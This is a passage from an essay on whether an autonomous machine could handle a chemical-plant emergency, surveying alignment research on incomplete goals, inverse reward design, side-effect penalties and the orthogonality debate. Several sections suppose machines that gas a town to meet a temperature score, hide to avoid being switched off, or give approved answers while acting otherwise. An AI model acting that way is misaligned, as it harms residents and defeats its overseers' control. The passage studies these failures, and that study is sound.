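A machine can run ten thousand injections in a simulator without harming anyone, enough to measure a 3% failure rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point. But this would be the simulated inhibitor's failure rate, which may differ from the real one's. If the programmers didn't know that the contents react with water, the machine could flood ten thousand simulated vessels and wrongly learn that flooding is safe. Varying the simulated plant helps somewhat. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments favours machines that learn what causes what. But the machine would still be learning the causes that the programmers put into the simulator.

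Accident records come from real plants, but they can mislead because operators don't choose their actions at random. The invented records below show how many emergencies left people badly hurt.

| Emergency | Operators injected | Operators vented |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Severe | 8 of 10 (80%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| All | 17 of 100 (17%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

Venting looks much worse than injecting overall, but only because operators usually saved it for severe emergencies, where it did better. A machine can correct for this if the records include severity, but otherwise no number of similar records will fix the mistake. Richens and Everitt cite a theorem that observations alone are almost never enough to work out the effects of every possible intervention.

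Text covers far more subjects than a simulator or a set of accident records, and some of it reports experiments. A chemist who writes that a substance explodes in water may have tried it, or may be relying on someone who did. A language model can learn this from the text without repeating the dangerous experiment.

Some evidence suggests that a model trained to predict sequences can learn more than correlations. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which a model of the kind used for language was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered position, even for positions unlike any in its training. But Othello has simple and complete rules. Richens and Everitt also noted a dispute in 2024 over whether large models that score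 well on tests of causal reasoning are really reasoning about causes.

A machine can't learn from text that a particular valve has been shut since Tuesday, so it also needs sensors and up-to-date plant records. Text doesn't contain what nobody has found out either. In 1957, that may have included how water would affect the burning core at Windscale.

### Dividing the knowledge among specialists

Even if the choice needs wide knowledge, one machine may not have to hold all of it. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general intelligence can come from a collection of AI services, each of which performs a particular kind of task. Software engineers already build complicated services by combining simpler ones. In an emergency, a plant could likewise use separate services to predict reactions, track vapour and estimate how many people are downwind.

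This is a good objection to the idea that the plant needs one machine with encyclopedic knowledge. It is weaker against premise 5, because a collection of services that selects and carries out an action without human input is itself a machine in the relevant sense. The DeepMind theorems apply to a machine's choices, however it produces them. If the collection as a whole copes with enough changes, its choices determine a causal model just as a single program's would.

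Something must also decide which specialist to consult. In Drexler's proposal, some services coordinate others. A coordinator can ask all of them if there are five, but asking thousands may take too long, and selecting the relevant ones raises the frame problem again. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, then matching each task to the services near it. This should work well for finding a chemist, but it is less clear that it would match "cool the reactor" to a service that keeps school calendars when the calendar is relevant.

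The coordinator can know much less than its specialists. It has to know that vapour can reach people and that someone should check who is outside, but it doesn't have to calculate where the vapour will go. If it never asks about the school, the machine may vent during the sports day even if every specialist answers correctly.

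## Knowing which harms matter, and acting on it

Besides factual knowledge, premise 5 requires the machine to know which harms matter and to act on that knowledge. A machine scored only on temperature would open the vent no matter how accurately it forecast the gas.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device with this fault. The device, called the Outcome Pump, keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind and takes no instructions in English. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. He shows the device her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

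The pump has a regret button and steers away from futures in which its owner presses it, but a burning beam crushes him before he can. If he had forbidden explosions beforehand, his mother would have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He wants her alive, but also unburned and not traumatised. He would let the family dog die to save her, though he would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

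In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky rejected some readers' interpretation of the story as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He pointed out that the device in the story isn't an AI. His point was about the complexity of human values, meaning how much information it takes to describe them. He thinks this complexity affects how hard it is to give a machine the right goals but doesn't limit what a machine could understand or predict.

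Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how many futures the device can reach. The Outcome Pump can bring about almost anything physically possible, including futures its owner never imagined. A machine with five options needs only enough morality to rank those five, and a trip system with one safe action needs none. Yudkowsky put genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" in a separate class. But a plant machine moves out of that class as its owners connect it to more equipment, because each new pump, door or telephone line adds ways of cooling the vessel that nobody has ranked.

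### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more precise version of this worry in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. A physical limit stops all of them from rising together. The machine's score depends on some of these attributes but not all.

Whenever an attribute omitted from the machine's score is above its minimum, the machine can raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the score includes. So if the machine ever settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Russell's remark that a system pushes unpenalised variables to extremes is exactly true in this model.

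That needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster, and a small example illustrates them. Suppose people value the coolness of the vessel, *c*, and the cleanliness of the town's air, *a*, so the total value to them is *c* + *a*, in arbitrary units. Suppose also, using an invented formula, that the plant can reach only combinations for which e<sup>*c*</sup> + e<sup>*a*</sup> is at most 2. The machine's score is *c* alone.

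| Coolness (the machine's score) | Clean air (omitted) | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0.62 | −1.38 |
| −1.00 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.65 | −2.47 | −1.82 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |

The machine starts with a hot vessel and clean air. Cooling helps at first because it dirties the air only slightly. After the total reaches zero, each further bit of cooling does more harm to the air than it is worth. Coolness can approach about 0.693 but never reach it, while the air can keep getting worse, so the total falls without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in an invented video-recommendation system whose designers care about four things but score only two. Whichever two they choose, the system eventually leaves them worse off than when it started.

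The theorem has four conditions.

1. The score must always rise when an attribute in it rises. A goal such as "bring the vessel below 80 °C" fails this condition, because colder than that is no better.
2. The machine must keep pushing its score towards the highest possible value.
3. If one pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or undesirable. Suppose each unit of cooling always cost exactly one unit of clean air. The total would then stay the same however far the machine went, and the theorem would not apply.
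4. At least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough. If the vessel held so little vapour that clean air could never fall below −1, the machine would finish with a total of −0.51, which is still better than the −1.38 it started with.

When these conditions hold, the result doesn't depend on how the machine searches for better scores. However bad an outcome we name, the machine ends up producing one at least as bad, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

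An emergency satisfies the second condition only loosely, because a machine with a few minutes and a handful of options can't push anything without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a machine scored on temperature will gas the town in this emergency. It does show that a better optimiser makes an incomplete goal more dangerous. It also explains why such a goal can look harmless in testing, since designers who stop their trial at the third row of the table will see only improvement.

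Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two main remedies. One is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But in the example above, this machine could not cool the vessel, because the plant is already at its physical limit and any cooling would make the air less clean. They also admit it is hard to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

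The other remedy is to change the score as conditions change. At the start, a small amount of the plant's capacity does about 14 times as much good when used for cooling as for clean air, so temperature is the right thing to score. By the third row the two uses do equal good, and somebody should change the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular changes of this kind keep making things better, as long as the machine wastes nothing and doesn't alter the world too quickly for people to respond. But setting a new goal during the emergency is human input. A machine acting alone could only follow a schedule of goals written by its designers, who would have to know in advance when cooling and clean air would do equal good.

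### Treating the unfamiliar as possibly bad

Perhaps the machine could work out for itself that its goal is incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a machine should treat its stated goal as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and tests it on maps with grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which her goal doesn't mention, and may drive into it if it takes the goal literally.

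Their method asks which true goals would have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that she is likely to write a particular goal to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. In symbols, the probability of her writing a goal *g* is proportional to

exp(β × *V*)

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour that *g* produces in those situations, and β is higher the better Alice is at writing goals. There was no lava on her maps, so a goal that ignores lava and one that forbids it would have produced the same behaviour there. The fact that she left lava out is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

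The same reasoning applies to a machine whose designers tested it on a plant in an empty desert. Gas never reached anyone there, so the machine can't learn whether gas in the streets matters from the lack of a penalty for it. If the tests had included a town downwind and the designers had still left out the penalty, that would have been evidence that they didn't care.

The machine must then decide how to act under this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their robot to plan for the worst of the goals it considers plausible, because they wanted more caution than acting on an average of those goals would give. In simple tests, the robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain. It also did fairly well from raw sensor readings, without a purpose-built lava detector. It did worse when it relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar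 terrains, which might label lava as the target.

Planning for the worst goal can lead the machine to choose an option that does more harm on average. In the reactor case, suppose the machine assigns equal probability to venting doing no harm and doing 60 units, which gives the average of 30 used earlier. It injects the inhibitor, at 16.94 units, whether it averages or assumes the worst. But if the inhibitor has run out and the only alternative to venting is to flood the vessel, a machine that averages will vent. A machine that assumes the worst will flood, accepting a familiar harm of 50.95 units to avoid an unfamiliar one that averages 30.

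A cautious machine also needs a reference point to compare its plans with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that if a robot uses its starting position, it will tend to stay there when it is very unsure. That is sensible on a map where standing still is safe, but in an overheating plant the vessel will burst if the machine does nothing.

*Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that its robot would also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. At a plant, that might mean avoiding a new and better inhibitor. The method also fails if the true goal isn't among those the machine considers. For example, a machine that has no concept of a town can't account for its designers caring about one. The follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes no assumption about the form of the true goal, but still requires the machine to start with a probability for each possible goal.

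### Penalties for side effects

Another approach leaves the goal as it is and subtracts a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such a penalty into a baseline, which is the state of the world that the machine compares with the present one, and a deviation measure, which is how it calculates the difference.

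If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the machine has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a machine in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. In the reactor case, this behavior would help because the machine would try to stop the explosion. But afterwards it might also try to prevent harmless irreversible changes, such as the night shift eating a meal.

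The baseline can instead be the world as it would have been if the machine had never acted. In another of their examples, a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end, and the machine earns a reward for lifting it off. The machine then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without its help and letting it break reduces the penalty. A machine that used this baseline to run a plant might cool the vessel, earn its reward and then let the vessel explode.

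Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The machine is penalized only once for lifting the vase, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. It also predicts what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, to catch delayed effects.

The deviation measure is the more important choice at a reactor. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the machine a set of additional goals and calculate how well it could achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences, with gains counted as much as losses. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* measures how easily the machine could still bring about each possible state of the world, and averages only the losses across all states. Krakovna and colleagues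 point out that designers can count or ignore gains with either measure.

The table below uses two more goals. The invented figures show how well the machine could achieve each goal afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | Make the next batch | Keep the town's air clean | Penalty if any change counts | Penalty if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and the vessel explodes | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
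| Inject the inhibitor | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Open the vent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

When any change counts, injecting the inhibitor, which saves the plant cleanly, carries the same penalty as venting, which saves it but gasses the town. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the machine could achieve by doing nothing, here 0.7, and multiply it by a weight, which is 0.67 by default in their experiments. If cooling the vessel earns 1 point, injecting and venting both score about −0.15 and waiting scores 0, so the machine waits and the vessel explodes. With a weight of 0.5 the machine would act, but injecting and venting would still score the same. When only losses count, injecting scores 1, venting about 0.62 and waiting 0, so the machine injects.

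This result depends on the machine looking far enough ahead to predict the explosion. If it looks only one second ahead, doing nothing changes very little and the penalties are small. But it would also miss the poisoning, which takes minutes.

Turner and colleagues counted gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage a machine from hiding to avoid being switched off. Hiding lets the machine keep abilities it would otherwise lose. But preventing the reactor explosion also preserves its abilities, so it is hard to discourage one and not the other with a penalty based on abilities. Designers who want the machine to prevent the explosion but not hide have to specify that in some other way.

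Neither measure specifies which losses matter. An average over possible states counts a state where a crate is in the wrong corner as much as one where forty residents can't breathe. Turner and colleagues found, however, that the additional goals needn't resemble what people want. In a small simulated grid, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make a machine avoid a side effect. They suggest that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others, so a machine that preserves its ability to achieve random goals tends to preserve its ability to achieve the right one. Breaking a machine or blocking a corridor is bad for many goals at once, but poisoning people two miles away might be bad for very few of the goals that a plant machine could pursue.

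Krakovna and colleagues didn't claim a complete solution, and described avoiding these bad incentives as a bare minimum. Turner carried his method into his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which still aims to make mistakes correctable when the designers get the goal wrong. That aim makes sense for a factory robot whose designers can fix its goal tomorrow, but at an overheating reactor the machine has to pick an option even though every one may be irreversible.

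### Whether competence brings good aims

All of these remedies assume that a clever machine might pursue a bad goal. Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* argues that a sufficiently intelligent one wouldn't. The title refers to an imagined machine that is told to make everyone happy and decides to connect every human brain to a supply of dopamine. It continues even when its programmers protest that they never meant this.

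Loosemore thinks such a machine contradicts itself. It must know that its reasoning can go wrong and that programming errors happen. It has excellent evidence that its plan results from such an error, yet it treats the plan as beyond question, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that ignored this evidence would presumably have ignored evidence of its mistakes throughout its development, and he doubts that it could have become very intelligent. By the same argument, a machine clever enough to run a chemical plant would see that an operator who told it to cool the reactor didn't want it to gas the town, and would look for another way to cool it.

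The usual reply is that a machine may understand that its designers would object to venting and still not care. Its goal is to lower the temperature, and their objection is just another fact about the world. Its reasoning contains no mistake, because it correctly predicted that venting would cool the vessel.

This reply exposes a gap in Loosemore's argument about development. If a machine ignored evidence about how chemicals react, it would often fail to cool anything, so its builders would notice and correct it. But it could also ignore evidence about what its designers intended and cool the vessel just as well, and they might notice only when cooling the vessel conflicted with what they intended. Selecting machines that succeed at the task therefore favors accurate beliefs about chemistry much more strongly than concern for the town.

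Loosemore makes a stronger argument about design. He observes that real developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems, and that nothing forces them to build a machine that values efficiency above all else. They could have it check each plan against what they meant. Yudkowsky had worried that such a machine might rewire its programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore answers that a machine required to check before acting would have to check before doing that. This is a good answer if the requirement covers every action, but it implies that somebody has to build in the check and that intelligence alone doesn't produce good aims.

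In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examine a standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

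*Instrumental intelligence* is the ability to find good means to a given goal. *General intelligence* includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, but that a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control.

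Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imagined super-intelligent Go program. On the standard account, the program can work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off, but apparently it can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can look beyond the board to things like bank robbery can't also look beyond its goal.

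This objection applies well to the reactor. A machine that takes the school calendar into account is already using information from outside the vessel. It seems odd that it could identify the calendar as relevant to its plans but never evaluate whether anything besides temperature matters.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the machine can ask the question but will probably answer it according to its existing goal. In his example, a machine that wants to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer, so it doesn't switch. A plant machine that considered caring about the town would likewise notice that this might leave the vessel hotter.

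Häggström also separates two meanings of "accessible". A machine may be able to consider a claim, or it may be able to conclude that the claim is true. Any superintelligent machine can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from concluding that this is true. Whether it would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. The machine will disagree if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and if it means "causes suffering", the machine will agree but do it anyway.

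He admits that his argument would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He also concedes that his argument is partly circular, because his paperclip example assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the dispute.

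Human behaviour supports Müller and Cannon's argument, since people do revise their goals after thinking about them. But people start with many conflicting goals and can use some to criticise others. A woman who gives up a career to look after her father already cared about him. A machine that only minimises one number has no other goal by which to judge that one. The argument is therefore more persuasive for a machine with many competing concerns than for one with a single score. In either case, it offers little reassurance to the owner of a plant. Müller and Cannon accept that a very capable instrumental machine could do great damage if people designed it badly, and a machine that might come to care about the town after long reflection is of little use when the vessel will burst in ten minutes.

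The orthogonality thesis doesn't support the pessimistic version of premise 6 either. If any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with a good one. So if Häggström's reply is correct, designers have to put concern for the town into the machine, but the reply doesn't show that this is impossible.

### What language models' knowledge of values settles

Many of these arguments date from before language models could discuss ethics. Such a model can warn against flooding without a written rule, and it can explain, when asked, why venting during the sports day might hurt children. This is good evidence that a machine can represent much of what people care about without anyone listing it all.

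It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, if his 2024 note states his position correctly, because he was writing about what a machine wants. But it does make the designer's task look different. The owner of the Outcome Pump had to express his wishes as a distance from the centre of a building, whereas a designer with a language model can refer to "what the residents would object to", which the model can interpret reasonably well. Pessimists used to stress that programmers must specify a machine's goal before it is clever enough to understand them. But developers of language models usually train them on text first and shape their conduct afterwards, so much of the understanding is already there when the shaping begins.

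Even a rough understanding of which harms matter would be valuable if it entered the score. In the example with two attributes, leaving a harm out entirely is far worse than underestimating it. A machine that gives clean air no weight drives the total down without limit. If it gives clean air one tenth of its proper weight, it stops when coolness is about 0.60 and clean air about −1.71, for a total of −1.11, which is bad but better than the −1.38 at the start. With half the proper weight, the total is −0.12, close to the best possible.

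A model that understands which harms matter may still not use that understanding when it scores its options. It learns from text how both careful and careless engineers talk, and it could use that knowledge to predict either. Further training rewards some responses over others, but the reward is a proxy goal, such as approval from people who read the model's answers. Those readers can approve of a sensible paragraph about the sports day without learning what the model would do if it controlled the vent.

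Recent writing on AI agents still treats this gap as unsolved. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes it in the terms economists use for an employee whose aims differ from the employer's, and considers an incomplete goal especially risky in situations the agent's designers didn't anticipate. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and holds that nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. That claim is plausible for a written formula, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that learned its picture of human values from millions of people's writing, since nobody specified that picture.

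The 2026 paper also argues that the problem can arise even when the objective represents people's true goals, because the person and the machine may have different information. A plant machine might care about the residents as much as its owners do and still vent over an occupied town because its records wrongly show that the evacuation has finished. An observer who saw only the open vent could not tell this machine from one that didn't care. A tester could tell them apart by correcting the record and running the emergency again. The machine that cares should then close the vent and the other should leave it open, even if both had given the same excellent answer when asked about the sports day.

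## What general judgement is, and whether a machine can have it

A machine that knows the facts and gives each harm its proper weight still has to combine the facts and weights in a situation nobody prepared it for. That takes judgement, the last requirement in premise 5. Premise 6 is that a machine can have judgement or, in the rival version, that it can't.

General judgement is the ability to see what matters in an unfamiliar situation and weigh it well when no rule settles what to do. Edward Frederick saw what mattered at Three Mile Island when he recommended switching off the pit pumps, and Masao Yoshida weighed the considerations well at Fukushima when he kept the seawater flowing.

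### Knowledge, calculation and cleverness

Aristotle called something close to general judgement *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) contrasts it with *episteme*, scientific knowledge that holds everywhere, and *techne*, skill in making things. Practical wisdom is about how to act in particular circumstances. Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that someone who knows light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who just knows that chicken is healthy.

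People can have the relevant knowledge and still judge badly, as the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island did when he explained away the hot drain pipe. Judgement also differs from calculation. Anyone with a calculator can pick the best option from a finished table of expected harms, but deciding what goes into the table takes judgement.

Judgement also differs from general intelligence as AI researchers often define it. Müller's *Philosophy of AI* quotes a classical definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A machine that could cool any vessel in any plant by releasing toxic gas on people living nearby would do well by this definition. Aristotle used the word "cleverness" for the ability to find means to any end, and he held that practical wisdom also needs good ends.

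### Rules for applying rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant explained why no rulebook can replace judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a rule applies to the case at hand. If they use a second rule to decide, they must decide whether that one applies, and so on without end.

Suppose a plant's rule is to vent only if the town is empty, and three farmers have stayed behind with their cattle. The owners could add that a town with fewer than five people counts as empty. But then a bus with forty passengers drives through without stopping, and somebody has to decide whether they are "in" the town.

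Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but can't learn from instruction. He thought a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. Aristotle thought practical wisdom comes from experience. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) infers that programmers can't write practical wisdom into a machine beforehand, so the machine would have to learn it.

Kant's regress proves that anyone who applies a rule must at some point act without consulting another rule. People do this, so the regress can't make judgement impossible. Machines do too, in a simple way. A processor adds two numbers because of how its circuits are laid out, without looking up instructions for adding. The regress doesn't settle whether anything a machine contains or learns could make it respond *well* when it has no further rule to apply.

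### Turing on informal behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered a related argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. No set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. For example, a driver's rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one doesn't cover a fault that turns on both lights at once. According to the argument, people would be machines if they lived by a complete set of rules, but they don't live by one, so they are not machines.

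People plainly have no complete set of rules of conduct, but Turing pointed out that they could still be machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can be aware of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. People may still obey complete laws of behaviour, and Turing thought no amount of failed searching would show that they don't. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict new answers from the old ones.

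Learned systems now provide everyday examples. Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, recalls that early AI programs, which worked on explicit symbols, could prove geometry theorems but couldn't recognise pictures of cats. Neural networks can, although nobody has written a rule for identifying a cat from its pixels. The network's arithmetic is a law of behaviour in Turing's sense, but it contains no rule of conduct about cats.

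So a machine can do something well even when nobody can state the rules for it. But a network that recognises cats has learned from a huge number of examples, and there may be none of an overheating vessel upwind of a school sports day. *Should We Fear Large Language Models?* (2024) argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, bypassed judgement by drawing on its stored knowledge, though such models often outperform the average person where no true judgement is needed. If that is right, such a machine should do well in familiar emergencies and badly in unfamiliar ones.

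### Skill without stored facts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, found a regress like Kant's in AI programs. Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, believed that a few million facts would give a program common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus replied that the real difficulty was knowing which facts were relevant, and this is the frame problem again. Minsky proposed storing a description of each typical situation, such as a birthday party. But the program would need a second description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and a third to select the second.

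Dreyfus thought skilled people avoid the regress because they respond to situations directly, without representing facts about them. For example, people in a classroom ignore the chalk dust in the corners but feel drawn to open a window when the room gets too warm. In his view, experience has changed how the room looks to them without adding to a store of facts.

He found a possible mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. In Freeman's account, each smell that matters to a rabbit has its own stable pattern of brain activity, and the brain settles into a pattern the way a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Learning a new smell shifts all the other patterns. The pattern for a carrot reflects that the rabbit can eat it, rather than describing the carrot itself.

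Dreyfus didn't rule out computers doing this sort of thing, since Freeman had programmed his model on one, but he doubted that such a model would produce human intelligence without a human body. Things matter to people because of their needs, pains, size, ways of moving and culture, and he saw no chance of anyone programming a detailed enough model of all that.

A machine at a plant may not need a body. It has to respond to what matters to the residents, and it could do that without lungs, much as a toxicologist can find out what kills fish without having gills. Dreyfus could answer that the toxicologist has a body that can suffer and starts from that experience. A language model starts from what people have written about suffering. Whether that is an adequate substitute depends on what the machine then does.

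*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* suggests a similar gap concerning institutions, since practical wisdom depends partly on having a place in a network of people and offices. Yoshida presumably relied on knowing his staff and his superiors when he quietly told his staff to ignore an order he was about to give aloud. A machine acting without human input would have had no order to evade, but it would still have needed to know whom to believe about the evacuation.

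The skill Dreyfus describes can also mislead. He writes that people respond to a change only if it has mattered in the past. That works well in a classroom, but at Three Mile Island the operators' trained response to a rising water level was wrong. Such skill is at its best in familiar emergencies, where a simple automatic shutdown often does well too.

### Relevance and being alive

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that picking out what is relevant is not computation. They contrast a "small world", where every problem is well defined, with the "large world" that living things inhabit.

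1. In a large world, the features that might matter form no definite set and have no essential property in common.
2. An algorithm can work only within a frame that somebody has defined for it, directly or indirectly.
3. Finding the right frame is a further problem, and an algorithm for solving it would need a frame of its own, and so on.
4. Living things do pick out what is relevant, so they must do it by some means other than an algorithm.

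Jaeger and colleagues trace those means to being alive. An organism has to keep making and repairing itself or it dies, so some things are good or bad for it, and features of the world can be relevant to its survival. The thickness of water, for example, matters to a paramecium, which has to drill through it like syrup, but a porpoise barely feels it. An algorithm has only the goals that people give it, so Jaeger and colleagues think it never faces the problem of relevance.

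Someone who thinks machines can have judgement should object to the second step, which fits Dennett's robot R2D1 better than it fits a trained network. A trained network can respond to combinations of features that nobody defined. Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people still supply a learning system's frame, only less directly. People do supply its sensors and its training signal. But evolution also supplied human eyes and appetites, yet people can still see why a school calendar matters.

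They also compare relevance with Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently complicated formal system leaves some truths unprovable. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes Turing's reply that arguments from such theorems depend on the machine never making errors, and that intelligence doesn't require this. Likewise, a plant machine only has to notice the school. It doesn't need a complete theory of relevance, which Jaeger and colleagues themselves say no limited being, including a person, can have.

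Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm might superficially mimic the process. If the imitation keeps the vent shut during the sports day, the residents are as safe as they would be with the real process. The risk is that the imitation works in ordinary cases but fails in an unusual one.

### Minds that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the more sweeping claim that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons (*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, second edition, 2025). Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. They think mathematics can model such systems only partially, so no program can reproduce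 everything a mind does. Smith has said that overcoming this would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022).

Landgrebe and Smith's argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average over many individuals. They use a gamble from Ole Peters to show how the two can differ. In each round, a gambler's money grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, with equal chances. Averaged over all gamblers, money grows by 5% a round, but a gambler who wins as often as she loses is down 10% every two rounds. If everyone starts with 100, the average over a very large crowd after 20 rounds is about 265, while the typical gambler has about 35.

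The average of the crowd would therefore badly mislead her about her own prospects. Landgrebe and Smith see a related weakness in machine learning, which assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. People and their surroundings keep changing, so a model that scores well on past cases may still fail on the next one. The gamble is easy to model, but Landgrebe and Smith say real complex systems lack its regularity.

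The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the machine will fail. People also have only the past to learn from, and nothing guaranteed that Yoshida would read Unit 1 correctly. He misread it for most of an evening. Some things also stay the same when others change. Vapour still drifts downwind on sports day, for example, and Richens and Everitt proved that a machine with a good enough causal model can choose well after its surroundings change.

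The usual argument that a machine can have general judgement is that brains are physical. As Landgrebe and Smith set it out, the brain is a finite physical system, and physical laws govern how it changes. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system to any desired accuracy, according to a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch. So nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing what a brain does.

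Landgrebe and Smith are materialists themselves, but they answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They say that simulating a brain would take the equations and starting state for roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and for the brain's surroundings, which nobody can obtain. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one brain's history and wouldn't predict an open world.

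This is a good answer to anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to anyone who only wants a machine to choose well. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of one, and training produces networks that nobody could have written by hand. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) call the result of such training "implicit" mathematics and hold that it can emulate a mind only partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. But a machine deciding whether to open a vent needs only a good forecast of the next few hours' wind, and it may likewise need only part of what a mind can do.

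The physical argument is limited too, because even if it works, it shows only that a machine with judgement is possible in principle. Engineers may still be unable to build one. Some people also cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right function, and that the argument assumes there is a fixed function to find.

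### Caring about the world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought machines lacked judgement. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he separates reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which is deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. He develops the distinction in his 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

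*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes an example from Smith's book. A user tells a computer to copy a file to a memory stick, but a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. It can't do otherwise, because it can't distinguish that particular stick from "what is in the drive". For Smith, a system with judgement knows that its picture of the world may be wrong, gives the world precedence over the picture, and cares about the difference. Present machines don't "give a damn", a phrase Smith took from the philosopher John Haugeland.

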